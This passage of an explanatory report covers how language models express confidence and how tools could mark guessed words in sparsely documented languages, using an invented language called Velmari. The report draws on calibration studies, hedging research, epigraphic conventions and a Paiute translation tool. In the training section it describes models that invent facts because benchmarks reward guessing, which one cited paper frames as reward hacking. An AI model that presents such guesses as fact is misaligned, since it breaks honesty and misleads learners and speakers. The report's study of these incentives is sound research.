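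Letters were better calibrated than numbers in every language and with both models. When the researchers converted a to 1, f to 0 and the letters between to evenly spaced values, Llama3-70B's letters had an average ECE of 0.09 for words, against 0.24 for its numbers. The numbers were less precise than they look, because the models used only multiples of 0.1, and nearly all of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2. The list had an ECE of 0.33. *Entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05.

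Asking about every word also uses many more tokens. For Czech, the word-by-word number prompts for an Aya23 translation averaged about 6,800 tokens, against 130 for the list. That would be expensive for a company translating millions of pages, but it hardly matters for a Velmari lesson of 40 sentences, where judgements about single words would fit beside the trace.

The models' stated confidence had little correlation with their token probabilities. If the two pick up different errors, a tool that flagged a word when either was low might catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Marashian and colleagues did not test this combination. They also did not test any low-resource language, because hardly anyone has marked the errors in translations into one.

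### Overconfidence on hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for eleven models on six sets of English questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident mainly on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people, called the *hard-easy effect*, since the 1970s.

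The researchers also built a test in which they could vary only the difficulty. A model read a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models' confidence fell as the task became harder, but by less than the true probability did.

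The translation study fits this pattern. Most words in the models' translations into Czech or Russian were correct, so the test was easy, and the models' confidence tended to be too low. Supplying a word that no source records is a very hard test, so if a model states 60% for *orsel*, the true chance is probably much lower.

This is an extrapolation from English and may not hold in other languages. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, although that figure came from token probabilities and not from the confidence the model stated. Huang and colleagues, whom Grimbly cites, found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised confidence in many languages with little or no gain in accuracy. Newer models may be better calibrated. On the life-expectancy test, five models that reason before answering had an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for six that do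 not.

### Predicting failure for a whole language

PolyGloss, the model from Ginn and colleagues that divides words as it glosses them, offers a coarser estimate. It gives an expected error rate for a language instead of a confidence for each word. Ginn and colleagues trained it on about 340,000 glossed examples, with more than 2,000 languages in the full collection, and examined its *perplexity* in nine of them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

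Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to one token of the text. If it gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

Languages with higher perplexity had higher glossing error rates, and the relationship was close, with an r² of 0.95, where 1 would mean that perplexity predicted the error rate exactly. Ginn and colleagues suggest that glossing software could use this to decide whether to show the model's glosses at all:

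1. Choose the highest error rate that a linguist would tolerate.
2. Calculate the model's perplexity for the language and read off the expected error rate.
3. If the expected rate is below the limit, show the model's glosses.
4. If it is above, show the most frequent recorded gloss for each item, or show nothing.

The error rate here is the number of corrections needed per 100 correct glosses. PolyGloss's rate was about 7 for Tsez, 15 for Arapaho, 36 for Lezgi and 60 for Gitksan. If the limit were 30 and the predictions were accurate, the software would fall back for Gitksan, Lezgi and Ruuli (a language of Uganda) and show the model's glosses for the other six languages. That would have spared the Kotiria linguist many invented glosses from the earlier GlossLM.

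Nine languages are not many, and Gitksan is so far from the other eight that it may account for much of the close fit. People also normally calculate perplexity for a model like this on the correct output, so a linguist would first have to gloss some sentences by hand, and could then count the model's errors on them just as easily. Perplexity would be much more useful if it worked on unglossed text, but the published test does not establish that it does.

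The method also leaves errors unmarked in languages that pass. Arapaho would be well under the limit, but about one in seven items in its glosses would still need correcting, with nothing to show which ones. A tool could use perplexity to decide whether to gloss a language and word-level confidence to mark the doubtful glosses. Ginn and colleagues mention filtering by the model's confidence as a next step.

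### How little of this covers sparsely documented languages

The number of languages in these studies is impressive until one looks at which they are.

| Study | Languages | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | More than 100, all with professionally translated tests | Calibration and ranking |
| Grimbly | 16 African languages and English | Ranking and calibration |
| Datta and colleagues | English, German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | Ranking by detectors |
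| Kyriakou and colleagues | Six major languages | Ranking and calibration of a probe |
| Marashian and colleagues | Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian, Chinese | Confidence in words of a translation |
| Michael and colleagues | English | Stated confidence |
| Ginn and colleagues | Nine, including Gitksan | Error rate for a whole language |

The larger tests include only languages for which translators could produce hundreds of questions, which excludes most languages with just a short grammar and a wordlist. Gitksan, with 89 glossed sentences for training, is the clearest example of a sparsely documented language in the table, but the study that includes it did not measure whether confidence in a single gloss was reliable. The trend from high-resource to low-resource languages in Zhou and colleagues' results suggests that confidence would be less reliable for sparsely documented languages, but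 nobody has measured how much less.

### Estimating from the record

Even with a small record, a tester can roughly check a model's guesses by hiding part of the record and asking the model to fill the gap. For *kelamti*, the tester would hide each of the eleven recorded Velmari plurals in turn and see whether the model could produce it from the singular and the other ten plurals. If the model got all eleven right, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, would add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 12/13, or 92%. But even if 24% of Velmari nouns had irregular plurals, a sample of eleven would all be regular about one time in twenty. So 90% would be a reasonable confidence for *kelamti*, but 99% would be too high.

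Words like *orsel* need a different test. The tester could choose 50 words from the dictionary, ask the model for each one without showing it the dictionary, and count the correct answers. If the model got none right, its chance of inventing a correct Velmari word is probably below 6%, whatever confidence it outputs. A good score would be weaker evidence, because the dictionary may have been in the model's training data and *orsel* is not in the dictionary.

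## Deciding whether to fill a gap and how to mark it

After a tool has traced where each word came from and estimated how likely it is to be right, it must then decide what to print. In the Velmari sentence for "Grandmother weaves baskets from willow", *kelamti* ("baskets") is inferred and about 90% likely to be right, while *orsel* ("willow") is invented and probably less than 6% likely to be right. Suppose *ba*, which the dictionary gives only as "from (a place)", has a 65% chance of also meaning "made from". For each word, the tool can give its best guess, list several candidates or leave a blank. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong word would do, and marking the word as a guess can reduce that harm.

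### When a guess is worth offering

Let *b* be the benefit of a right word, *c* the cost of a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the guess is right. If a blank counts as zero, the expected value of offering the guess is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

The guess is worth offering when this is above zero, which gives a threshold for *p*:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

p × (b + c) > c

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong word does four times as much harm as a right one does good, then b = 1 and c = 4, and the threshold is 4/5. Suppose the tool marks the guess, and readers therefore check it before using it, which reduces the harm of a wrong word to c = 1. The threshold then falls to 1/2.

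| Guess | Probability | Value if unmarked (c = 4) | Value if marked (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kelamti*, "baskets" | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| *ba*, "made from" | 65% | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| *orsel*, "willow" | 5% | −3.75 | −0.90 |

Marking changes the decision only for *ba*. *Kelamti* is worth offering even without a mark, though it is worth more with one, and *orsel* is better left out either way.

This calculation overstates the value of marking. A right word may be less useful when marked, because the reader has to check it. If its benefit drops to 0.8, the threshold for a marked guess rises to 1/1.8, or 0.56. Some readers will also ignore the mark. If half of them do and the benefit is still 1, the average harm from a wrong word is 2.5 and the threshold is 0.71, so the model should again leave a blank instead of offering *ba*. At that benefit, offering *ba* is better than leaving a blank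 only if more than about 71% of readers heed the mark.

The rule also works only if the probability is well calibrated.

### Different costs for different uses

A guess that is harmless in one document can be dangerous in another. The harm figures below are made up, on a scale where the benefit of a right word is 1.

| Use | Cost if unmarked | Threshold | Cost if marked | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
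| Private reading aid | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Dictionary entry | 19 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Medical notice | 99 | 0.99 | 49 | 0.98 |

Someone who reads a Velmari story at home can tolerate many wrong guesses, since the next line will often make the mistakes clear. A false dictionary entry can mislead learners for decades, as the wrong words in the Cree books might have done. Marking guesses helps a great deal in dictionaries, because their users expect labels and can act on them.

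Marking a guess helps much less in a medical notice. A patient can do little with a note that the "two" in "take two tablets" is 70% certain. Small risks also add up. If each of ten words has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole sentence has only an 82% chance of being right. A tool should therefore draft the notice for a qualified speaker to correct, and leave the dose in a language the patient reads.

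Weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the harm of a gap depends partly on values, so a developer should not do it alone. One community might welcome marked guesses in a children's lesson, while another might want only words that its elders have approved.

### Offering several candidates

A list of candidate words is useful to a reader who can choose between them. Suppose a tool offers three words for "willow" with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%. A speaker who would recognise the right word finds it in the list 70% of the time. A learner who wouldn't recognise it is right 40% of the time by taking the first word, or 23% by picking at random. Listing three words instead of one doesn't help this learner, who now sees at least two wrong words.

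Historians already use ranked lists of guesses to restore damaged Greek inscriptions. Ithaca, a model that Assael, Sommerschild and colleagues described in 2022, takes the surviving text with the gap marked and returns up to 20 possible restorations, each with a probability. In tests on letters that the researchers had hidden, its first choice was right for 62% of the gaps, and the list of 20 included the right answer for 78%. Historians restored 25% correctly on their own and 72% with Ithaca's suggestions. They did better than the model's first choice, presumably because they could reject restorations that made no historical sense.

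The same group's Aeneas, published in 2025, does similar work for Latin and also retrieves inscriptions with comparable wording. Historians who tested it found these parallels a useful starting point in 90% of cases. Parallels give the reader something to weigh besides a probability, and linguists want something similar from glossing software.

A model filling gaps in Velmari could use the same format, but its guesses would be less accurate. Ithaca was trained on about 78,000 inscriptions and Aeneas on about 176,000, and many inscriptions repeat stock phrases. The Velmari record is four short stories, which contain few such phrases to complete.

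### The case against too many blanks

The threshold above treats a blank as costing nothing, which is often wrong. If a blank has a cost *d*, the guess is worth offering when:

p > (c − d) / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 4 and d = 1, the threshold for an unmarked guess drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

A learner who gets a page of blanks may give up, or turn to a chatbot that answers everything. A strict tool would leave many blanks. When Grimbly required models to have an error rate in African languages no higher than their rate in English, the models could answer fewer than 8% of the questions. Blanks also discard good inferences. Few teachers would want a tool to withhold the regular plural of a recorded noun just because nobody wrote the plural down.

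An unexplained blank can also mislead, because a reader may conclude that Velmari has no word for willow, much as Grambank's coders sometimes entered "no" where a grammar didn't mention a feature. The tool should report that it found no word in the record and list the sources it searched.

Guessing can do harm that is easy to leave out of *c*. A reader may remember *orsel* and forget the warning. An elderly speaker who sees *orsel* on a screen may accept it out of politeness or self-doubt, and the researcher then loses the chance to hear the real word. If Velmari has no word for willow, its speakers might prefer to borrow one or describe the tree, and a model should not make that choice for them.

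Filling a gap is easiest to justify when the form follows a recorded rule, as *kelamti* does, and hardest when it requires inventing a root, like *orsel*. A reasonable default would be to offer inferred forms, marked as guesses, and to show invented roots only when a user asks for them.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. It wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. A Claude model that followed both principles would do what it could with the sentence without passing off *orsel* as a real word.

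The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which OpenAI still called its formal framework for model behaviour in March 2026 (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*), lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm of a model's mistakes. However, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest of five levels of authority. Context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for realistic pirate talk sets aside the guideline against swearing. A user who asks for "just the translation" might also unintentionally switch off the marking of guesses.

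The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This agrees with the threshold rule. Hedging reduces both the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one, but a hedged wrong answer is still worse than no answer.

Neither company sets a numerical threshold, and no single threshold could suit both a reading aid and a dictionary. Developers who want a firm policy for a sparsely documented language will have to write it into their own tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

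### Marks that scholars already use

Historical linguists put an asterisk before a reconstructed form that no source contains. Nobody wrote down Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European and many Asian languages, but linguists reconstructed its word for "hundred", \*ḱm̥tóm, by comparing Latin *centum*, Sanskrit *śatám* and related words. Grammarians also put an asterisk before forms that speakers reject, such as "\*oxes", so a learner who saw \*kelamti could take the asterisk to mean "reconstructed" or "wrong".

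Editors of inscriptions and papyri use the Leiden conventions, which scholars agreed in that Dutch city in 1931.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [abc] | Lost letters that the editor has restored |
| [...] | Three lost letters that the editor has not restored |
| ạ | A damaged letter that is uncertain outside its context |
| (abc) | Letters that the editor has added to write out an abbreviation |
| ⟨abc⟩ | Letters that the ancient writer left out or got wrong |

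These marks distinguish a restoration from a blank, and a letter that is hard to read from one that is completely lost. Apart from an optional question mark, they show little about how sure the editor is. Readers can also understand the marks and still rely too heavily on the restored text. In his 1989 article *History from "Square Brackets"*, the historian Ernst Badian criticised colleagues for building arguments on words that existed only in editors' restorations. Those colleagues were experts who knew what the brackets meant, so a learner is unlikely to be more careful with an unfamiliar symbol.

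Dictionaries for language revival have room for labels in plain words. The last fluent speaker of Mutsun, a language of central California, died in 1930. Natasha Warner, Lynnika Butler and Quirina Geary compiled a Mutsun dictionary from the surviving records, published in 2016, and labelled the reconstructed entries. Someone looking up one word can easily read a label, but five labels in a five-word sentence would make the sentence hard to read.

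### How the Owens Valley Paiute tool handles missing words

Jared Coleman's translation tool for Owens Valley Paiute, a language of eastern California with a handful of fluent speakers, leaves a word in English when it lacks the Paiute equivalent. In *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages*, Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues (2024) compare this to a student who doesn't know the Spanish word for "dog" and writes "el [dog] comió la manzana ayer".

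The tool works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the English into simple sentences with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object.
2. An ordinary program looks up the Paiute words and adds the right endings, following rules that people wrote.
3. The language model turns the program's English description of the result back into a normal sentence, so that the user can see what the Paiute means.

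The language model never writes Paiute, so it cannot invent a root. The 2024 version's vocabulary fits on one page. For "Birds will migrate and return", the system's output begins with *[migrate]-wei tsiipa-uu*. The ending *-wei* marks the future, *tsiipa* means "bird", and *-uu* shows that the bird is far from the speaker. A learner can see how to build the sentence and that they need to look for the Paiute word for "migrate". In a test of the last step, the system translated 98 of 100 random Paiute sentences accurately into English.

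A sentence can have gaps at every root. Coleman, Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages*, translate "The king wore a crown" as *[crown]-neika [king]-uu ma-[wear]-ku*, with all three roots left in English. They scored each translation twice for similarity in meaning to the original, once with the English words in place and once with blanks instead. This one scored 0.995 with the English words and 0.541 without them, slightly below the average of 0.569 for two unrelated sentences. The difference between the two scores is a useful measure of how much a translation relies on its placeholders.

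A second version, called the Builder, chooses words one at a time from the Paiute vocabulary, so it can look for a substitute when a word is missing. Given "The chef prepared a meal", the standard version left "chef", "prepare" and "meal" in brackets. The Builder wrote *[chef]-uu tuunapi-neika a-zawa-ku*, "the chef cooked the food", leaving only "chef" in English. Substituting words this way is a good alternative to guessing or leaving a blank when an approximate meaning is enough. The Builder is slower, and with GPT-4o it cost 58 cents per translation, compared with 1.5 cents for the standard version.

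Both versions produce only sentences that their rules allow, so Coleman told Smithsonian magazine that the output "will always be grammatical". Coleman and colleagues also tested three designs in which a language model wrote the Paiute directly, using a short grammar, a dictionary search or extra training on 393 sentence pairs. All three sometimes broke the rules, and one added a noun ending to a pronoun in "He works".

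In an interview for WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts*, Coleman says the tool does not give wrong translations when it lacks the answer. That is largely true of missing words, but the brackets do not mark every choice the tool makes. Both papers include a translation of "My brother and I went hiking" that means only "Brother went. I went," and nothing in the Paiute shows that the hiking was left out. The 2024 translation has *[brother]-uu*, a brother far from the speaker, while the 2026 one has *[brother]-ii*, a brother nearby. The English doesn't specify the distance, so the tool must have guessed without marking the guess.

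An explanation in words can cover such changes. According to Loyola Marymount University's *Revitalizing Critically Endangered Languages via Large Language Models*, the tool might respond to "The dog is running and jumping" by explaining that it can't translate the sentence exactly and offering "The dog is running. The dog is jumping." The tool's published word list translates *yotsi*, the Paiute verb in the second sentence, as "fly". The verb may well mean both "jump" and "fly", but a learner would need to see the entry to know that.

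### Do models' hedging words match their confidence?

Chatbots usually mark doubt with hedging words such as "probably" or "I think". Readers don't need a key to understand these words, but they are only useful if the model uses each one for roughly the same level of confidence every time.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reflect a model's confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They let each model give hedges its own meanings, so "perhaps" could stand for high confidence as long as the model was consistent. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its repeated answers that did not contradict it, then averaged these estimates over the sentences containing each hedge. Within one set of questions, this average predicted the model's confidence in new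 sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a reader could learn little from whether a model chose "probably" or "possibly".

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as an option, and only 0.27 when they left it out. Telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made the hedges even less distinct. A tool could perhaps rely on whether a model hedges, but it should not build a five-step scale on which hedge the model chooses.

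A phrase such as "very likely" can also mean a different probability in a model's answer than it does to a reader. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 words and phrases, mostly from earlier psychology experiments. They then worked out which probabilities for these phrases would best predict whether a model's answers were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

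| Phrase | Value for people | Value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

For GPT-4o, "I think" was a better sign that an answer was correct than "very likely". The exact figures may be unreliable, since a value of zero for "likely" would mean that the model was almost always wrong when it used the word. The method also pulls the figures for similar phrases closer together, and it appears to judge similarity by spelling, so it would treat "likely" and "unlikely" as similar.

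The fitted values still improved predictions. On one set of maths problems, ranking GPT-4o's answers by the human values did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, while the fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6. So the hedges contain some information, but extracting it took 300 questions with known answers from each set. Both studies used English. GPT-4o is an old model, but the newer models Liu and Cohan tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had much the same trouble distinguishing one hedge from another.

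### How readers take a hedge

Even an accurate hedge fails if readers ignore it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested this with 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers combined the results with a separate test of how often models' most confidently worded answers were wrong.

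| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Confidently worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. German and French speakers treated weak and moderate hedges much as they did in English. In Japanese, people relied more on hedged answers, however strong or weak the hedge. Japanese speakers often hedge as a matter of style, so they may hear "I think" as politeness. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, using weak hedges in 59% of its answers, but the extra hedging did not protect readers because they discounted it.

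People also tended to rely on unmarked answers even more than on answers that expressed confidence. A tool that marks its guesses therefore makes its unmarked words look safe. This helps readers when those words are attested, but it makes any guess the tool fails to mark more dangerous.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* used models from 2024, trivia questions and widely spoken languages, so its percentages may not apply to a Velmari dictionary. Its practical lesson is to test the warnings on the people who will read them, in the language they will read them in, because an English hedge translated word for word may be too weak for speakers of another language.

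### Choosing a form of marking

| Form | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging word | "probably *kelamti*" | Needs no key | Models and readers use it inconsistently |
| Number | 90% | Allows a threshold and can be tested | Looks more precise than it may be |
| Symbol | °kelamti | Fits inside a sentence | Needs a key |
| Label | "inferred" | A search of the record can check it | Takes up space and gives no probability |

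Labels can come from a search of the record, so they need not depend on the model's own confidence. The hedging studies make this advantage more important. Where only that confidence is available, a few letter grades may work better than percentages, as they did in Marashian and colleagues' tests.

A tool can combine these forms by putting symbols in the sentence and the labels, numbers and sources underneath. The symbols should not already mean something else to readers. Square brackets, for example, enclose restored letters in an inscription, pronunciations in a phonetics book and English words in the Paiute tool.

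Here is the Velmari sentence with a degree sign for an inferred form, a question mark for a recorded word in an unrecorded use, and brackets for an English word where the tool found nothing:

**Sona tiru °kelamti ?ba [willow]**

| Word | Meaning | Status | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sona | grandmother | Attested | Not estimated | Dictionary, p. 41 |
| tiru | weaves | Attested | Not estimated | Dictionary, p. 47; sketch, p. 14 |
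| °kelamti | baskets | Inferred | 90% | *kelam*, dictionary, p. 22, with plural *-ti*, sketch, p. 9 |
| ?ba | made from | Form attested, this use invented | 65% | Dictionary, p. 3, gives only "from (a place)" |
| [willow] | willow | No word found | None | Searched the dictionary, sketch and all four stories |

A user who asks for the withheld guess could get a version that ends in ‡orsel, labelled "invented, below 6%". A tool that reads the sentence aloud should use the English word "willow", because listeners cannot hear a symbol.

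### Keeping the marks attached

Colours, footnotes and pop-up notes are usually lost when someone pastes a sentence into a lesson or a message. Symbols typed next to the word last longer, though an editor may delete them to tidy the text. An English word in brackets is the hardest marker to lose, because even without the brackets readers will see that "willow" isn't Velmari.

The safest place for the full information is a set of separate data fields that travel with the word. A record for *kelamti* might contain:

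- **Form and meaning:** *kelamti*, "baskets"
- **Status:** inferred
- **Step:** noun *kelam* plus plural suffix *-ti*
- **Sources:** dictionary, p. 22; sketch, p. 9
- **Confidence:** 90%, from the test on eleven recorded plurals
- **Origin:** name and version of the model, with the date
- **Checked by:** nobody yet

Editors of ancient texts already do something similar. In EpiDoc, a standard for digital editions of inscriptions, an editor tags restored letters as "supplied" and can add the reason and a level of certainty. Software then uses the tags to display the Leiden brackets. A reader can hide the brackets without removing the information from the file.

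The fields help only if other programs keep them. When a tool exports words to a format with no place for a status, such as a two-column vocabulary list, it should leave the guesses out by default.

### When an inferred form becomes attested

Guesses need a way to become attested, but repetition should not be enough. If *kelamti* appears in ten lessons that all came from the same tool, the evidence for it is still eleven other plurals. A workable rule has three conditions:

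1. A speaker produces the form unprompted, or someone finds it in an independent source, with the same meaning.
2. The speaker or source did not get it from the model, directly or through someone else.
3. An editor records the speaker or source, the place and the date, and keeps the old status in the entry's history.

A researcher could show a speaker a picture of several baskets and ask what they are. If the speaker answers *kelamti*, the form is now attested. If the answer is *kelamu*, the guess was wrong and the researcher can record an irregular plural. Asking "Is *kelamti* right?" gives weaker evidence because people often agree with a suggestion, so a yes should only be labelled "accepted by a speaker". Rudes confirmed the old Tuscarora suffix with an open question, by asking for the name of a plant.

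The second condition gets harder to satisfy as the tool's output spreads. After a few years of lessons, a younger speaker may say *kelamti* because it was on a worksheet. The most useful inferred forms are therefore worth checking early, while some speakers have never seen the tool. If a language has no speakers left, only a newly found document can settle whether an inferred form is correct, and some forms will stay labelled "inferred" permanently.

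Speakers may also adopt an invented word. If Velmari speakers start calling willows *orsel*, it becomes a real word of their language, and the dictionary should list it with a note on when and how it originated. Without that note, a later linguist might compare *orsel* with tree names in neighbouring languages and draw conclusions about Velmari's history from a word a model made up.

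## Training a model to mark its guesses

A separate tool can search the record and add marks to a model's output, but most people who ask a general chatbot for a word in a sparsely documented language don't have one. They would benefit if developers trained the model itself to mark its guesses. Ordinary training does little to encourage such marking and may discourage it.

### What ordinary training does

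Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on example requests paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

After pretraining, a model's probabilities can be quite accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

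But even a well-calibrated model will write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues distinguish between patterns, such as spelling and grammar, and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

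In a sparsely documented language, a root may appear only once, in a dictionary entry, while a plural ending like Velmari *-ti* appears repeatedly. A model is therefore likely to learn the endings before the roots. It will then invent words with correct grammar, like the Irish verb *shraitheamar*.

### Instruction tuning raises confidence

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on instruction data in high-resource languages. They tested the models on two sets of exam questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. The table shows average results on the 42-language test for one of the instruction datasets.

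| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 33% | 37% | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 37% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 44% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Calibration got worse after tuning for all three models, though only slightly for Mistral. In Yoruba, which was absent from the instruction data, accuracy did not change but confidence rose. On the 29-language test, however, Mistral's calibration improved a little.

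Skipping instruction tuning would not be a good solution, because a model needs it to follow a request such as "mark every word you are unsure of". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning may distort models' internal calibration but improve how they express confidence in words.

### How label smoothing works

Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence with *label smoothing*, which changes the target that the model learns to match. Suppose the model has only four possible next tokens and the first is right. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for that token and zero for the others. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K tokens:

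new target = (1 − β) × old target + β / K

With β = 0.1 and K = 4, the right token's target becomes 0.9 + 0.025 = 92.5%, and each of the others gets 2.5%. The model is trained to minimise a loss, which is the sum over the four tokens of each token's target times the negative logarithm of the model's probability for it.

| Model's probability for the right token | Probability for each other token | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
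|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 2.5% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.001 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training therefore pushes the model past 99.9%, while smoothing makes 92.5% the best choice. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, but the same principle applies.

In the 42-language test, smoothing brought Gemma's calibration error back down from 0.32 to 0.04, and Llama's from 0.07 to 0.03. Average accuracy hardly changed. The researchers applied smoothing only to the instruction data, so developers can take the same precaution without extra text in Yoruba or any other low-resource language.

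Smoothing would not teach a model to mark *orsel*, though, because it discourages extreme confidence in every token. Huang and colleagues did not report whether it made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, and they tested it on multiple-choice questions, not translation.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to remove guessing partly because of how people test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If *orsel* has a 5% chance of being right, writing it earns an average of 0.05 points, compared with zero for a blank.

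"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below an otherwise fair answer containing invented facts. Developers use scores like these to choose their data, methods and models, so a model that guesses has an advantage.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t) points. The penalty is three points when *t* is 75%, the same threshold as in the rule for deciding whether to fill a gap.

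Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. To reduce guessing, they had each model answer twice and leave a blank if its answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated a one-point penalty for mistakes, the same method raised all four scores. Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score with the penalty rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

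Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero when each mistake lost them three or nine points, even though the question included the penalty. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Dictionaries need thresholds about as high as these penalties imply.

### Objections to the argument

A model may guess because it has learned that guessing is rewarded, or because it cannot tell that it lacks the answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both causes but does not separate them by experiment. For Velmari, better rewards could help a model that has some internal sign that *orsel* is doubtful, but they would do much less for a model without one.

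In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) defend an extreme form of the second view. They argue that language models guess because of their design, since they must always continue the text and cannot detect that a fact is missing. In their view, no reward can fix this, and only an outside program can, by checking claims against a database and forcing the model to abstain.

The claim that rewards cannot help seems too strong. Classifiers can often detect a model's errors from its activations, so some models contain usable signs of error, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of the Dinka sentences it was given. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call such refusals one more learned pattern, but a learned pattern is still useful if it appears in the right places. Their case for outside checks is stronger, since only a search of the record can establish that a word is attested. But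 a program that blocked everything outside the Velmari dictionary would also block *kelamti*, even though that word is probably right.

There is also a commercial objection. In a Live Science essay, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Estimating uncertainty could also take much more computing, according to Futurism's summary of the essay, *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. Casual users may well leave, but linguists and language teachers have different needs, and a general chatbot could apply stricter rules only when someone asks about a language it has little training data for.

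The proposal's main weakness for marking guesses is that it allows only right, wrong and blank answers, with no category for a marked guess such as "*kelamti*, inferred, 90%". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 article that scoring should eventually cover hedged answers, and that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the stated confidence as well as the answer. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The result *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is:

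R = y − (q − y)²

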